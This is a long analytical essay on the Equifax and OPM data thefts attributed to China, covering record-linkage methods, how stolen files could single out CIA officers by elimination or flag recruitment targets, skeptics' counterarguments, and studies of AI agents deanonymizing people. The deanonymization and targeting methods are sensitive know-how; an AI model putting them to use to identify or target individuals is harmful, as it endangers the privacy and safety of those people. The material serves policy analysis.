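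China denied the charges the day after they were announced. CGTN's *China says it never engages in cyber theft after U.S. charge* (2020) quoted Geng Shuang, a foreign ministry spokesman, as saying that China's government and military "never engage in cyber theft of trade secrets". Read literally, this does not deny stealing personal data for intelligence purposes, which the 2015 agreement between Xi and Obama had not covered either. But Geng also said that China opposes cyberattacks of any kind, and the Associated Press' *China Denies Cybertheft Following Equifax Accusations* (2020) reported the statement as a denial of all hacking. Geng then accused the United States of hypocrisy, citing Edward Snowden's disclosures of American surveillance. None of these statements addressed the specific claims about servers and dates, so they do little to weaken those claims.

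### The data that never went on sale

Brian Krebs argued long before the indictment that the thieves were not ordinary criminals. By February 2020, two and a half years after the theft, he had seen "exactly zero evidence" that a collection anywhere near that size had appeared on criminal markets. Identity thieves would probably have tried to sell the data sooner.

This makes a criminal gang a less likely culprit, but it isn't evidence against China in particular, because any country's spy service would have had the same reason to keep the data to itself.

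It is also hard to be sure that nobody sold any of the data. Krebs noted that criminals were already selling many Americans' Social Security numbers and birth dates, taken from other companies. A Social Security number looks the same whichever company lost it, so a small batch from Equifax could pass unnoticed among the rest. A private sale might leave no public trace. The absence of an open sale modestly supports the case for a state operation, but the technical evidence matters more.

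### Barr's warning

Barr said that thefts like this one "can feed China's development of artificial intelligence tools" and help create "intelligence targeting packages", presumably files on people a spy service wants to watch or approach. He was talking about several thefts, including those from OPM, the health insurer Anthem and the Marriott hotel chain. He did not explain how names and Social Security numbers would help develop AI.

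Barr was warning about what China could do with the data, and he gave no example of China having done it. The indictment doesn't allege any use of the data after the hackers downloaded it. Barr also described the Equifax theft as one of "credit and other information", which suggests the hackers took much more financial detail than investigators found.

The Equifax records alone would be a poor basis for targeting people. They can confirm a person's identity and often where they have lived, but not where they work. They are more useful to a spy service that can match them with fuller records, such as the OPM files.

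## How can stolen files single people out?

A spy service that holds several stolen collections can cross-index them to fill gaps in each. It can also draw conclusions about people who are missing from a collection that should include them. How much it learns depends largely on the numbers involved, which are much more favorable for finding American spies than for finding Americans to recruit.

### Joining two sets of records

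Records from two stolen files are easiest to match when both include a number that belongs to only one person, and Social Security numbers come close to this. An ordinary office computer can look up all 21.5 million Social Security numbers from the OPM files in the Equifax data.

Tidying the data beforehand takes more work. Equifax explained that the stolen tables labeled columns inconsistently, so a first name might appear under FIRSTNAME, USER_FIRST_NAME or FIRST_NM. Its investigators standardized the columns with help from the security company Mandiant, and the thieves would have had to do something similar. Some of the stolen Social Security numbers had no name beside them, but anyone who also held the OPM files could use them to find some of the missing names.

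Airline passenger lists usually have names and birth dates but no Social Security numbers, so matching them to other files takes record linkage. *A Theory for Record Linkage* (Fellegi and Sunter, 1969) gave this a mathematical theory. Its method compares two records one field at a time. Each field has two probabilities: *m*, the chance that two records of the same person agree on it, and *u*, the chance that records of two different people agree on it by coincidence. If the records agree, the field adds log₂(*m*/*u*) to a score. If they disagree, it adds log₂((1 − *m*)/(1 − *u*)), which is normally negative. Two records with a high total probably describe the same person, those with a low total probably don't, and someone has to check the cases in between by hand.

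Splink's *The Fellegi-Sunter model*, a guide to free software that does this, suggests typical values. Two records of the same person might agree on the birth date 98 percent of the time, allowing for typing errors. Two strangers drawn from a thirty-year age range share a birth date about once in 10,000. Each point added to the score doubles the odds of a true match. Agreement on the birth date adds about 13.3 points, and disagreement subtracts about 5.6. Agreement on sex adds only about 1, because half of all strangers agree on it. Agreement on a rare surname adds more than agreement on a common one.

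Suppose a service wants to find an airline passenger in the 21.5 million OPM files from a name and birth date. About 2,150 strangers in the files would share the birth date. If one in 200 of them also has the passenger's surname, and one in 100 of those 11 or so people has the same first name, the service should expect about 0.1 false matches. So if the service knows that the passenger has an OPM file, a match on name and birth date is right about nine times in ten. But only about one American adult in twelve is in the files, so for a passenger picked at random, the same match would be wrong slightly more often than right. A middle name or an unusual surname would settle most of these cases.

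Real records are messier, because people move house, marry and change their names. Schnell and Weiand (2026), in *The Illusion of an Automated German Census*, simulated matching German government registers on names, birth dates and similar details, using an invented population of 80 million. In some plausible scenarios, the program missed between 500,000 and a million true matches per register. They also describe a real pilot project that was able to add tax numbers to Germany's weapons register for only about 90 percent of the people listed.

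Missed matches would be a serious problem for a census, but a spy service might be satisfied with finding 90 percent of the people it was looking for. Missed matches matter more when the service wants to learn something from a person's absence from the files, because it can't tell a failed match from a missing file.

Matching has also become easier since 2015. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (Dasanaike, 2026) describes a program that needs no worked examples and can search a million records for 1,000 people in about ten minutes on one graphics processor. It also matches names in Chinese, Russian and other scripts to their English forms. A Chinese intelligence service could use something similar to find a business contact in Shanghai whose name an American applicant had typed in English letters, although many Chinese names look identical when spelled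 that way.

### How many people are in both sets?

Nobody has published a count of the people who appear in both the OPM and the Equifax data, but a rough estimate is 12.5 million. The Equifax hackers took the Social Security numbers of 145.5 million people, equal to about 58 percent of the roughly 252 million American adults in the Federal Register's *Estimates of the Voting Age Population for 2017* (2018). The estimate assumes that they took the numbers of the same share of the 21.5 million people in OPM's background investigation records.

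This calculation assumes that someone with an OPM file was as likely as any other adult to be in the Equifax data. They were probably more likely, because the adults whom credit bureaus miss are mostly people who have never borrowed, and few of those apply for clearances. A few other errors make the estimate too high. For example, some people in the OPM files had died by 2017, and the Equifax total may include dead people. These errors are probably smaller, so 12.5 million is more likely to be too low than too high.

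OPM's two thefts show how badly the independence assumption can fail. Under that assumption, about 360,000 of the 4.2 million people in the personnel theft would also have been in the background investigation theft. IAPP reported that the real number was 3.6 million, ten times as many. The overlap was so large because both sets mostly described people who had worked for the government or wanted to. The Equifax estimate can't be nearly that far off, because the overlap there cannot exceed 21.5 million people.

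Even 12.5 million matches would add little to the OPM files, because an SF-86 already has nearly everything the hackers took from Equifax.

### What the other thefts would add

Of the other thefts that Barr blamed on China, the one from Anthem would help most with cross-indexing. According to the Department of Justice's *Member of Sophisticated China-Based Hacking Group Indicted for Series of Computer Intrusions*, hackers took records on about 78.8 million people, including Social Security numbers, employment information and income. An intelligence service could match these exactly to the Equifax records and learn where many of those people worked. The department's list of stolen data includes health identification numbers but no diagnoses, although early reports described the data as medical. The charges, which no court has tested, name one Chinese citizen and an unidentified associate and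 don't accuse any government agency.

The Marriott theft began in 2014 at Starwood, a hotel group that Marriott bought two years later, and went undetected until 2018. According to the FTC, the American consumer protection regulator, the hackers accessed 339 million guest records worldwide, including 5.25 million unencrypted passport numbers. The FTC does not say who they were. Chinese border officials see the passport number of every American who enters China, so a Chinese intelligence service that had the stolen records could match them to its own by passport number.

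The evidence is weakest for the airline records. Carrier Management (2015) carried a Bloomberg report that the OPM hackers had also broken into United Airlines and taken passenger lists, which show who flew where. The report relied on anonymous sources, and United told CRN that such reports were "pure speculation" (*United Airlines Breached By China-Based Hackers*).

James Lewis, a security researcher at a Washington think tank, gave Bloomberg an example of how China could use passenger lists. Suppose Chinese counterintelligence suspects a Chinese official who flew to Papua New Guinea on June 23. The lists would show which Americans flew there on June 22 or 23. The search relies on their trips coinciding, so the official and the Americans don't have to appear in the same database. It could also turn up tourists, so counterintelligence would want to check the names against the OPM files.

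All of this assumes that one organization has all the data. Jeff Schmidt, a security consultant, warned in CRN that China's hacking groups don't all share information. If the PLA stole the Equifax data and the MSS stole the OPM files, the two sets may well have been kept separate.

### Finding officers by elimination

CIA officers can stand out because they are missing from the stolen OPM files, since the agency ran its own background checks. OPM held the files of State Department employees, so a Chinese officer could compare them with a list of staff at the US embassy in Beijing. US officials said anyone missing from the files could be a CIA officer, according to a *Washington Post* report that HeraldNet ran as *CIA pulled officers from Beijing after breach of federal personnel records*.

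The strength of this clue depends on how complete the files are. For example, in an embassy with 190 real diplomats and 10 intelligence officers under official cover, a staff member chosen at random has a 5 percent chance of being an officer. If the stolen files include 95 percent of the diplomats and 5 percent of the officers, an average of 9.5 of each will be missing, so someone missing from the files has a 50 percent chance of being an officer.

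| Share of diplomats in the files | Share of officers in the files | Diplomats missing | Officers missing | Chance that a missing person is an officer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 9.5 | 9.5 | 50% |
| 80% | 5% | 38 | 9.5 | 20% |
| 95% | 50% | 9.5 | 5 | 34% |

A list on which only about half the people are officers would still save the service a great deal of work. Following 200 people around Beijing takes a very large team. In the first row of the table, the service could concentrate on 19 people and expect to have nearly all the officers among them. It could mostly ignore the other 181, who would include fewer than one officer on average.

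The second row assumes that the files cover only 80 percent of the diplomats. Files from before 2000 may be missing, and a misspelling or a change of surname may keep the service from matching some that it has. With this coverage, the list of suspects grows to about 47, and four in five of them are innocent.

In the third row, the CIA has planted ordinary-looking records for some of its officers, so half the officers appear in the files. The chance that a missing person is an officer falls only to 34 percent. The officers with planted records are much better protected than that figure suggests, because they are now among about 185 people whom the service has little reason to follow.

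Nobody outside the government knows whether the CIA did anything like this. In *The OPM Hack*, Knake argued that it should have protected its officers somehow, because if commentators could work out the elimination trick within a week of the news, the agency's counterintelligence staff should have dealt with it long before. That's a reasonable expectation, but it isn't evidence of what the CIA did. Knake also pointed out that the method doesn't expose officers who work without official cover, since they aren't on an embassy's staff list.

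A service would rarely rely on the files alone. RANE's *The CIA confirmed the hacking of the U.S. Office of Personnel Management* (2015) lists other signs that give officers away, including their office in the embassy, their car, the length of their posting, and a house where the last three undercover officers also lived. Local employees often notice these things. Suppose one such sign is five times as common among officers as among diplomats, and is unrelated to whether a person has a file. Seeing it in someone who is missing from the files would raise the chance that they are an officer from 50 percent to 83 percent, or from 20 percent to 56 percent with the less complete files. Elimination would add nothing about the CIA officers whom embassies, according to RANE, openly declare to the host government so that they can work with the local service.

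The hackers would not need to work by elimination if they had reached a list of the officers themselves. The intelligence agencies keep clearance records in a separate database called Scattered Castles. Roll Call's *OPM Database Might Have Connected Hackers to Covert Operatives' Records* summarized the work of the journalist Shane Harris, who reported that officials had begun preparing to copy records from OPM's system into Scattered Castles. Intelligence officials had earlier worried that merging the databases would expose covert staff to hackers. Harris described a possible connection between the databases, but not a theft from Scattered Castles.

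### Searching for recruits

Finding people who would agree to spy is much harder, because very few would. Suppose 1 in 10,000 of the 21.5 million people in the OPM files is recruitable, or 2,150 people. The service writes a rule that scores everyone on factors such as debts, foreign relatives and job changes. Suppose the rule is very good and flags 80 percent of the recruitable people but only 1 percent of everyone else.

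The rule finds about 1,700 real prospects, but it also flags 1 percent of the people who would never spy, or about 215,000 people. It improves the service's odds eighty times over, yet fewer than 1 in 100 of the roughly 217,000 names on the list are real prospects. For half the names to be real prospects, the rule could wrongly flag only about 1 in 12,500 of the people who would never spy. Nothing on a form that people fill in to get a job is likely to predict treason that well.

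The base rate fallacy is judging a test by its accuracy while ignoring how rare the thing it looks for is. Schneier on Security describes a test for sociopaths that is correct for 90 percent of people. If 4 percent of people are sociopaths, nearly three-quarters of those who test positive are not. The recruits in the invented example are 400 times rarer than those sociopaths.

Researchers have had the same argument about finding terrorists. Sageman (2021), in *The Implication of Terrorism's Extremely Low Base Rate*, estimated that about 3 in every 100 million people in the West become jihadist terrorists each year, and concluded that any imperfect set of warning signs would flag many innocent people. Jonas and Harper, in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining*, argued that governments should instead get better at finding and combining information about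 specific suspects. Cross-indexing is a good way to do this, but the searcher needs a name to start from.

The comparison with terrorism is imperfect because a spy service, which doesn't have to arrest anyone, can tolerate more mistakes than the police. If it writes to 100 people about consulting work and 99 ignore the message, it has lost little, although one of them may report it. A service also doesn't need 1,700 sources, and the OPM files can help it choose which people to approach. If 1 in 100 people on the list has access to something valuable, the service can cut the list from 217,000 names to about 2,170, including about 17 real prospects. Each name is no more likely to be a real prospect than before, but a determined service could work through a list of that length.

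More data might improve the rule for singling people out. Peter W. Singer, a fellow at the think tank New America, suggested in the Los Angeles Times' *China and Russia are cross-indexing hacked data to target U.S. spies* (2015) that a spy agency could look for employees with security clearances to blackmail by checking the OPM files against records stolen from Ashley Madison, a dating site for married people. That would identify people with something to hide, but not which of them would give in to a threat rather than confess to their spouse or employer.

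Anonymous writing might be more revealing. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) found that AI agents were already reasonably good at working out who was behind an anonymous online profile by searching the web and weighing possible identities. An engineer's complaints about the boss under a false name are more recent evidence of a grievance than anything in an SF-86. But many people complain about their bosses and very few of them spy, so the base rate problem applies here too. Stolen files are useful for identifying people and learning what they have had access to, but they are a poor guide to who will cooperate.

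### What lasts and what goes stale

Clapper told senators in 2015 that the OPM theft was "a gift that's going to keep on giving for years". Some of the stolen data will stay useful longer than the rest. Birth dates and fingerprints don't change, and Social Security numbers almost never do. A record that someone worked for a military intelligence unit in 2009 also stays true, however they describe their career now. CNN reported a concern that China would use the files to recognize future intelligence employees when they tried to enter the country. The files could still be used this way decades after the theft.

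Addresses and phone numbers go out of date much faster. Schnell and Weiand cite a check in Hamburg that found discrepancies in about 4 percent of addresses, even though German officials update their registers continually. Thieves don't receive those updates. If one person in ten moves each year, fewer than a third will still be at the same address after eleven years. Passport numbers change when Americans renew their passports, normally every ten years. Debts, salaries and feelings about an employer can change within months, and these are the details a recruiter would most like to know.

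An intelligence service can use the lasting details in a stolen file to update the stale ones. RANE's analyst, a former criminal investigator, used to type a name and a Social Security number or birth date into commercial databases and get a detailed profile that included addresses, vehicles, marriages and arrests. A foreign government can pay for access to many of these databases, and can hire a lawyer or private investigator to search the more restricted ones. So an SF-86 from 2014 could still help a service find someone's current address, if the service cared enough about that person to look.

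Elimination becomes less accurate as the stolen files age, and no commercial database will fix that. Diplomats who joined after the theft are missing from the files, just as a CIA officer would be. If half of the 190 diplomats in the imaginary embassy had joined since 2015, and the files held all the others, about 95 diplomats and 9.5 officers would be missing. The chance that a missing person was an officer would be 9 percent, not much better than the 5 percent the service started with.

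## Why did skeptics doubt the data would be exploited?

Within weeks of OPM announcing the breach in June 2015, Robert Knake made the fullest case that China would get little out of the files. According to Outside the Beltway's *Was China OPM Hack Fair Game?*, he had just stepped down as director for cybersecurity policy at the National Security Council. He was answering Ian Bremmer, the founder of a political risk consultancy, who had called the theft debilitating to American human intelligence "for a generation" in Business Insider's *The massive China hack on US data*.

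Knake's *Placing the Office of Personnel Management Hack in Perspective* called the known loss a big one for privacy but not for intelligence. At the time, OPM still put the loss at 4.2 million personnel records, though the press was already reporting that the hackers also had SF-86s, the forms used for security clearance investigations. Knake expected OPM to say so if it found that the SF-86s had been stolen, and it did on July 9.

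That leaves most of his essay's arguments unaffected, because they already assume that the thieves had the SF-86s. Knake also stuck to his view. Six weeks after the full figure came out, he said at a public discussion that of all China's crimes in cyberspace, this was the one he was "least worried about" (Feuerberg 2015, *Seriousness of the OPM Data Breach Disputed*).

### Knake's five arguments

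Knake thought a stolen secret loses much of its value once the victim knows about the theft. If the theft had stayed hidden, the United States might have spent years working out why China knew so much. Because the United States had discovered it, it could move exposed officers to other work and might even find a way to use the files against China.

But OPM noticed nothing until nine months after the copying began, according to The Cipher Brief, and until then nobody could take precautions. Discovering the theft also didn't undo it. Michael Hayden, who had run both the CIA and the National Security Agency, said in an interview circulated by BreachExchange, "I don't think there is recovery from what was lost". Knake's argument works best for an agency that can reassign its own staff, and much less well for millions of contractors, retirees and spouses. Even at the CIA, Knake accepted, many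 officers might spend the rest of their careers at a desk.

He also thought the CIA would already have protected its officers' covers, and in August he called it "ridiculous" to suppose that the agency would leave that job to OPM. Valeriano and Coulthart, in *Espionage in the Digital Era*, agreed that much of the alarm rested on "spy fantasies". They added that intelligence agencies could still hire new people, or take on government employees who had never applied for a clearance. The CIA reportedly withdrew officers from Beijing later in 2015, which suggests that it did not think every cover was safe. But the withdrawal also fits Knake's point that an agency with a warning can limit the damage.

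Catherine Lotrionte, a former counsel to the president's intelligence advisory board, said at the August discussion that the files could also endanger foreigners, because China might learn which of its own citizens had been talking to an American officer. Protecting the officer's cover helps those people only if the cover holds.

Knake argued that the stolen data gave the thieves little new help with resetting passwords or phishing. Someone with an employee's SF-86 could answer the personal questions that websites ask before resetting a password, but those questions were weak protection anyway, and he had never seen a federal agency rely on an online reset for anything critical. Most serious intrusions already began with phishing, and attackers could find plenty of material for it on LinkedIn and Facebook. He conceded that the stolen data could make a bad problem worse.

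This is probably right about the average victim. But a spy service often wants one particular person, and the extra detail is most useful against careful people, who may also have the best access.

Finally, he argued that the threat of blackmail is overstated. He knew of only one American case since the Second World War, that of Clayton Lonetree, a Marine guard at the Moscow embassy whom a KGB agent seduced. He also argued that the clearance process removes the leverage. If an applicant admits to past drug use and gets the clearance anyway, nobody can threaten to tell the government. Dave Aitel, who ran a computer security company, went further and told Business Insider, "There is no blackmail threat".

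Knake overstated how strict the clearance process is. He wrote that money troubles and affairs quickly get an application rejected, with "no benefit of the doubt", but the guidelines tell officials to weigh the whole person, so some people with such problems do hold clearances. He also left out threats to tell a spouse and, more importantly, threats against relatives in China. Peter Mattis wrote in War on the Rocks that Beijing treats all ethnically Chinese people as its own citizens and punishes them far more harshly than other foreigners, which makes threats against relatives and friends more credible than threats against the American being pressured.

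### Could Chinese agencies digest so much data?

Knake doubted that the files were worth much. In *The Impact of China on Cybersecurity* (2015), Jon Lindsay, then a researcher at the University of California, San Diego, questioned China's ability to absorb and use stolen data, especially in the most advanced industries. A shorter version, the Belfer Center's *Exaggerating the Chinese Cyber Threat*, attributes the difficulty to information overload and to offices within the bureaucracy keeping information from one another. It came out in May 2015, a month before OPM announced the theft, and Lindsay was writing mainly about industrial secrets.

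Some of his argument doesn't apply to personnel files. A factory with stolen plans for a fighter aircraft still needs the right materials, machine tools and experienced engineers, but an intelligence officer who reads that a visiting American used to work on submarines can act on it immediately.

The overload argument partly applies to these files. A computer can search the form's fields for an employer or a country of birth, so nobody has to read all 19.7 million applicants' files. That would take one analyst almost 10,000 years, at one file an hour for 2,000 hours a year. But the investigators' interview notes would have been much harder to search in 2015, and most of them probably went unread unless an officer already had a reason to open the file.

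Of the skeptics' arguments, the one about compartmentalization applies best to other cases. Mattis thought many provincial offices of the MSS could not identify useful people without leads from headquarters. The files could help these offices only if headquarters shared some of its most valuable data with them, and their quality was very uneven. Headquarters had reason to hesitate, because in 2012 a vice minister lost his post after reports that one of his aides had spied for the United States since the 1980s.

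In June 2015, Joel Brenner, a former head of US counterintelligence, described the OPM files as a gold mine for anyone recruiting spies. Later that year, he disputed Lindsay's reassuring account in the journal *International Security*. Pu (2015), in *Article Review 38*, largely accepted Lindsay's argument but objected that China could cause the United States serious trouble without catching up with it technologically. Spying on officials seems a good example, since it requires no advanced industry.

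Private Chinese companies may also have processed stolen data for China's spy agencies. US officials make this claim in the Business Standard's *Tech giants are giving China a vital edge in espionage*, a reprint from the magazine *Foreign Policy*. According to SOFREP, the magazine interviewed 36 current and former officials, and the data included the OPM and Equifax files. The officials' evidence is not public, but if they are right, Lindsay identified a real shortage of capacity, which the agencies then met by borrowing from companies that handle huge amounts of data every day.

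### What the skeptics' claims predict

| Claim | What we should see if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The United States can manage a loss it knows about | Most of the harm comes before mid-2015 | China keeps using the files successfully for years |
| The CIA had already protected its covers | Its officers in China carry on as before | The CIA has to withdraw officers, or China picks them out by their missing records |
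| The files add little to password theft and phishing | Hackers break into victims' accounts no more often than those of similar people outside the files | Phishing messages contain details that appear only on an SF-86 |
| Blackmail is rare, and the clearance process blunts it | Almost no spy cases involve a threat to reveal something from an SF-86 | Several cases do |
| Chinese agencies cannot digest or share so much data | They look up single names, and each service uses only what it stole | One operation draws on data that different services stole |

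Most of these tests require information that governments keep secret. The closest thing to an early public result came on April 10, 2017, when several security officials discussed the theft at a conference in Virginia. Mary Rose McCaffrey, a former CIA security director then at the defense contractor Northrop Grumman, said there was "a lot of supposition" but, to her knowledge, "no concrete evidence" that anyone had become a target as a direct result of the theft, Federal News Network reported.

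Charlie Phalen, whose bureau ran the government's background investigations, thought the greatest harm was to public trust. He expected the files to give an adversary "a little bit of an edge" on him, and said he would take much the same precautions as before. But Bill Evanina, the government's top counterintelligence official, said agencies were still assessing the damage. McCaffrey, who was outside government, was therefore speaking before they had finished.

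Her statement is fairly good evidence against mass blackmail. Suppose China had threatened 1,000 people, and each had a 5 percent chance of making a report that reached someone like McCaffrey. The chance that she would have heard nothing is practically zero. With 20 people, that chance rises to about 36 percent, so a small campaign could easily have escaped her notice.

The lack of evidence is much less informative about the other uses. An officer may never learn that Chinese counterintelligence has identified them. Someone who gets a flattering offer of consulting work can't tell whether the sender found them in the OPM files or on LinkedIn. In these cases, we would expect "no concrete evidence" in 2017 whether or not China was using the files.

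### The case that China would use them

Mattis argued in War on the Rocks that the MSS had a strong motive in 2015 to use whatever might produce a success. Three of its vice ministers had fallen to scandal in three years, and its record against the United States was poor. It had paid $70,000 to Glenn Duffie Shriver, an American who failed twice to join the State Department and then applied to the CIA. US counterintelligence caught him during that application, and he never supplied any intelligence.

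Mattis attributed much of China's success in spying on Taiwan to its detailed knowledge of Taiwanese officials, their families and their retired colleagues. In almost every case, Chinese intelligence had recruited former officials who were visiting or working in mainland China, then used them to reach colleagues still in government. Taiwan had convicted 33 people of espionage-related crimes in five years. The OPM files could give the MSS similar knowledge of Americans.

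This argument is more useful than a general warning about blackmail because Mattis specified who would be at risk. If he was right, American spy cases involving the MSS should have become more common after 2015, and many should have involved former officials who traveled to China. Such a rise would not by itself show that the stolen files caused it, since the MSS was becoming more aggressive anyway. A better test would be to compare people in the files with similar people who got their clearances after the theft, but only the government has the data to do that.

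Mattis thought the files improved the ministry's chances without guaranteeing success. He compared the advantage to starting every inning of a baseball game with runners on base.

Ian Brown, a US Marine Corps helicopter pilot, described a more dramatic use of the data in War on the Rocks' *Imagining a Cyber Surprise* (2018). In his scenario, China uses the OPM records to break into the private accounts of American service members just before it moves forces into the South China Sea. Sailors in Japan find their families' bank accounts empty. Hackers lock medical records, plant incriminating material in commanders' accounts and post a fake video of Americans assaulting civilians on Okinawa. The armed forces spend several days sorting truth from lies, and by then China has achieved its aim.

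The skeptics had not considered this kind of attack, which requires neither recruits nor victims with guilty secrets. But it would take much more than the OPM files. An SF-86 may help someone answer a bank's security questions, but emptying thousands of accounts on the same day also means defeating the banks' other defenses. Brown's evidence that China might be planning such an attack was that the hackers had neither sold the data nor demanded a ransom. We would equally expect this from an intelligence service that kept the files to look people up. His scenario is also very hard to test, because under it nothing would happen until a crisis.

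### Has AI removed the limit?

Lindsay's argument about overload depended on how much text people and computers could process in 2015. Ruiz (2026), a civilian adviser to the US Air Force on cyber policy, argues in *Machine Overmatch* that AI has since made it practical to collect data on whole populations and analyze it later. She writes that China could build large numbers of digital dossiers on real people, and that even fairly inaccurate ones could reduce the time it takes to find a potential insider. She concedes that combining very different data sets is still difficult, and that experts do not think China can yet simulate a rival's society in real time. Her essay is mostly about what the technology allows, and doesn't describe a dossier that anyone has found.

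Experiments give a better idea of what AI can do with scattered text. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026), Ko, Jeong and colleagues repeated a well-known attack on anonymous Netflix records. They gave AI agents a few film ratings from one person, with errors added to the scores and dates, and asked which of 1,000 anonymous records was that person's. With two ratings, GPT-5 was right 79 percent of the time, compared with 56 to 60 percent for the older method, which experts had designed for this task. Claude 4.5 did slightly worse than the older method. With eight ratings, all of them were right at least 97 percent of the time.

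The larger change is that the work takes less labor, because the agents needed only a general description of the task. In another test, Ko and colleagues gave an agent 40 anonymous search histories and access to the web. The agent identified the people behind 10 of them, and the researchers confirmed those names from public evidence.

In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) tested newer models on 822 invented interviews, each based on public facts about a real person. The best five setups named the right person about 47 or 48 percent of the time. When Wen and Li kept only the names that the models had marked as high confidence, the share of correct names rose from 18–45 percent to 89–97 percent for six of the setups. A spy service could therefore ignore most of the bad guesses without having a person check each one.

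Two of the five best setups used Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, which anyone can download. A Chinese service could run them on its own computers, where no American company could see what it was doing or cut it off.

Updating the stolen files is also cheap. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, an AI agent correctly identified 226 of 338 users of a technology forum, at a cost of $1 to $4 per profile. If updating an OPM file from the web costs about the same, an intelligence service could update the files of a shortlist of 2,170 people for less than $9,000. Updating all 21.5 million would cost between $22 million and $86 million, which a large state could afford.

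These tests probably overstate how well AI would do against people who avoid publicity. Wen and Li chose people who had introduced themselves on Reddit and linked to pages about their work, and the forum users had originally linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. But the agents had to find a name, and anyone holding a person's SF-86 already knows it. Searching the web for recent news of a named engineer is easier.

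Some evidence suggests that Chinese organizations want to use AI this way. *Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025) reports that the PLA has designed intelligence systems based on generative AI and has probably bought some. Documents from GoLaxy, a private Chinese firm, describe using AI to build profiles of US lawmakers, according to The Diplomat's *For Beijing’s Foreign Disinformation, the Era of AI-Driven Operations Has Arrived* (2025).

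Companies that sell such services have reason to exaggerate. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes a Chinese firm's boast that it had located more than 100 American warships by combining ship and flight data, but US officials doubted that such firms could penetrate stealth communications. Wang, Lathrop and colleagues found in *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* that many PLA decision-makers also expect major difficulty fitting AI into their work.

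So AI has largely dealt with the overload that Lindsay described. An intelligence service that could only search the fields of an SF-86 in 2015 can now use AI to read the interview notes too. But AI doesn't make the PLA share its files with the MSS, and these experiments didn't test whether it can pick out someone who would agree to spy.

AI also strengthens Knake's argument that the stolen files add little to what was already available. An attacker who can use a model to write a convincing phishing message from a LinkedIn page has less need of an SF-86. Wilde (2025) points out in *Data-Broke* that a foreign government can now buy personal and location data on American officials that it would once have had to steal. But the OPM files contain details that data brokers rarely sell, such as an applicant's own list of foreign friends and what a former boss told an investigator.

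## What evidence is there that the data were used?

The public evidence that China used the OPM files comes almost entirely from American officials, most of whom would not give their names. Their claims deserve some weight because they saw intelligence that outsiders can't see. But many of them described conclusions rather than things they had observed. In 2015, two of the best-placed officials contradicted each other within ten days.

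### Evanina and Clapper

*China and Russia are Using Hacked Data to Target US Spies* (Bennett and Hennigan, 2015) appeared in the *Los Angeles Times* on August 31, 2015, less than two months after OPM disclosed the full loss. It reported that both countries were cross-indexing stolen American databases to find intelligence officers. Unnamed officials told the reporters that US intelligence had seen evidence of the MSS combining the OPM files with records from the health insurer Anthem and from United Airlines. Two officials said such cross-indexing had compromised at least one secret network of American engineers and scientists who gave technical help to undercover operatives abroad.

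Bennett told PBS News Hour that these engineers and scientists had ordinary day jobs and security clearances, and occasionally moonlighted for the intelligence agencies. This makes the claim more believable, because OPM probably held files on many cleared engineers at private companies. A clearance alone wouldn't show who was moonlighting, since so many engineers have one, but a clearance and an odd pattern of foreign trips might.

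It is much less clear what happened to the network. "Compromised" could mean that a foreign service had learned the members' names, or that it had approached or detained some of them. Bennett said officials had evidence that China was using the data, but added, "We don't know exactly how they are using it". His one example was a warning to government employees about strangers at airports who seem to have a lot in common with them, and he didn't describe anyone who had met such a stranger.

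William Evanina, who ran the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, was the only official who spoke on the record. Asked whether adversaries had used hacked data against American operatives, he said, "Absolutely". The Washington Examiner's *Russia, China 'aggressively' identifying U.S. operatives* (2015) reported that the details were classified and that officials had identified only one compromised network. The question was about hacked data in general, and about Russia as well as China, so Evanina could have been right even if nobody had ever used an OPM file.

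But on September 10 James Clapper, whose office included Evanina's center, told the House Intelligence Committee about the OPM files, "Thus far we haven't seen any evidence of their usage of that data," according to a transcription in emptywheel's blog post *What If the Intelligence Community Is Looking for the Wrong Malicious Use*. Nextgov's *Intelligence Chief* (2015) reported that he called the risk to intelligence staff overseas great but stressed the word "potentially". Associated Press' *Intelligence chief* (2015) reported that he was deeply worried China would use the files to expose or blackmail operatives.

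The two men may have been talking about different data. Both could then be right, but the newspaper's account would still be in doubt, because its sources had specifically named the OPM files. Clapper may also have been unwilling to confirm secret intelligence at an open hearing, or the agencies may have disagreed. He told the committee that they had differing degrees of confidence even about who was responsible for the theft.

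Clapper also said that the United States had lost some of its technical access to other countries' systems because of leaks and better foreign defenses, so his agencies could have missed signs that the data were being used. Later that month he said investigators lacked the detail to determine what the hackers had taken and that the published figures were a worst case, Federal News Network reported. If an agency doesn't know whose files China has, it can't easily check whether China is approaching those people more often than others.

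Evanina's answer is good evidence that some foreign service had used some stolen data by August 2015, but weak evidence that it had used the OPM files in particular, because his superior said the opposite about those files soon afterward.

### Did the CIA leave Beijing?

At the end of September 2015 the *Washington Post* reported that the CIA had pulled some officers from the US embassy in Beijing. Current and former officials called the move a precaution, according to the reprint in HeraldNet. They feared that China could identify CIA officers by looking for embassy staff who had no OPM file. CNN (2015) reported at about the same time that officials had judged that staff in China from the CIA and two other intelligence agencies were at risk of exposure.

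Clapper denied the story on November 2. When asked at a conference whether the CIA had removed officers from Beijing, he said "No" and did not elaborate, according to The Washington Post's *U.S. intelligence head* (2015). The Hill's *Intelligence head* adds that he told the audience not to believe everything they read in the media. The CIA declined to comment both times.

Both accounts could be narrowly true, for example if the CIA canceled new postings but left the officers already in Beijing in place. No public evidence settles the question. Either way, the report concerns what the CIA feared, and a precautionary withdrawal wouldn't show that China used the stolen data. If the CIA did withdraw officers, it lost some of its ability to work in China, which could have happened even if China never opened the files.

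### Followed from the airport

The fullest account of how the data may have been used is the journalist Zach Dorfman's *China Used Stolen Data to Expose CIA Operatives in Africa and Europe*, published in Foreign Policy in December 2020. It was the first article in a three-part series for which he interviewed more than three dozen current and former officials, though individual claims rest on far fewer people.

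Three former officials told Dorfman that around 2013 Chinese intelligence began quickly identifying undercover CIA officers who flew into African and European countries for sensitive work. In some cases, the surveillance started as soon as an officer cleared passport control. Some of it was so obvious that American officials thought China wanted them to notice, but in other cases the CIA detected it only with technical equipment. China had a strong motive, because the CIA was using the growing Chinese presence abroad to meet and recruit sources in places like Djibouti whom, one former official said, it could not get to in Beijing.

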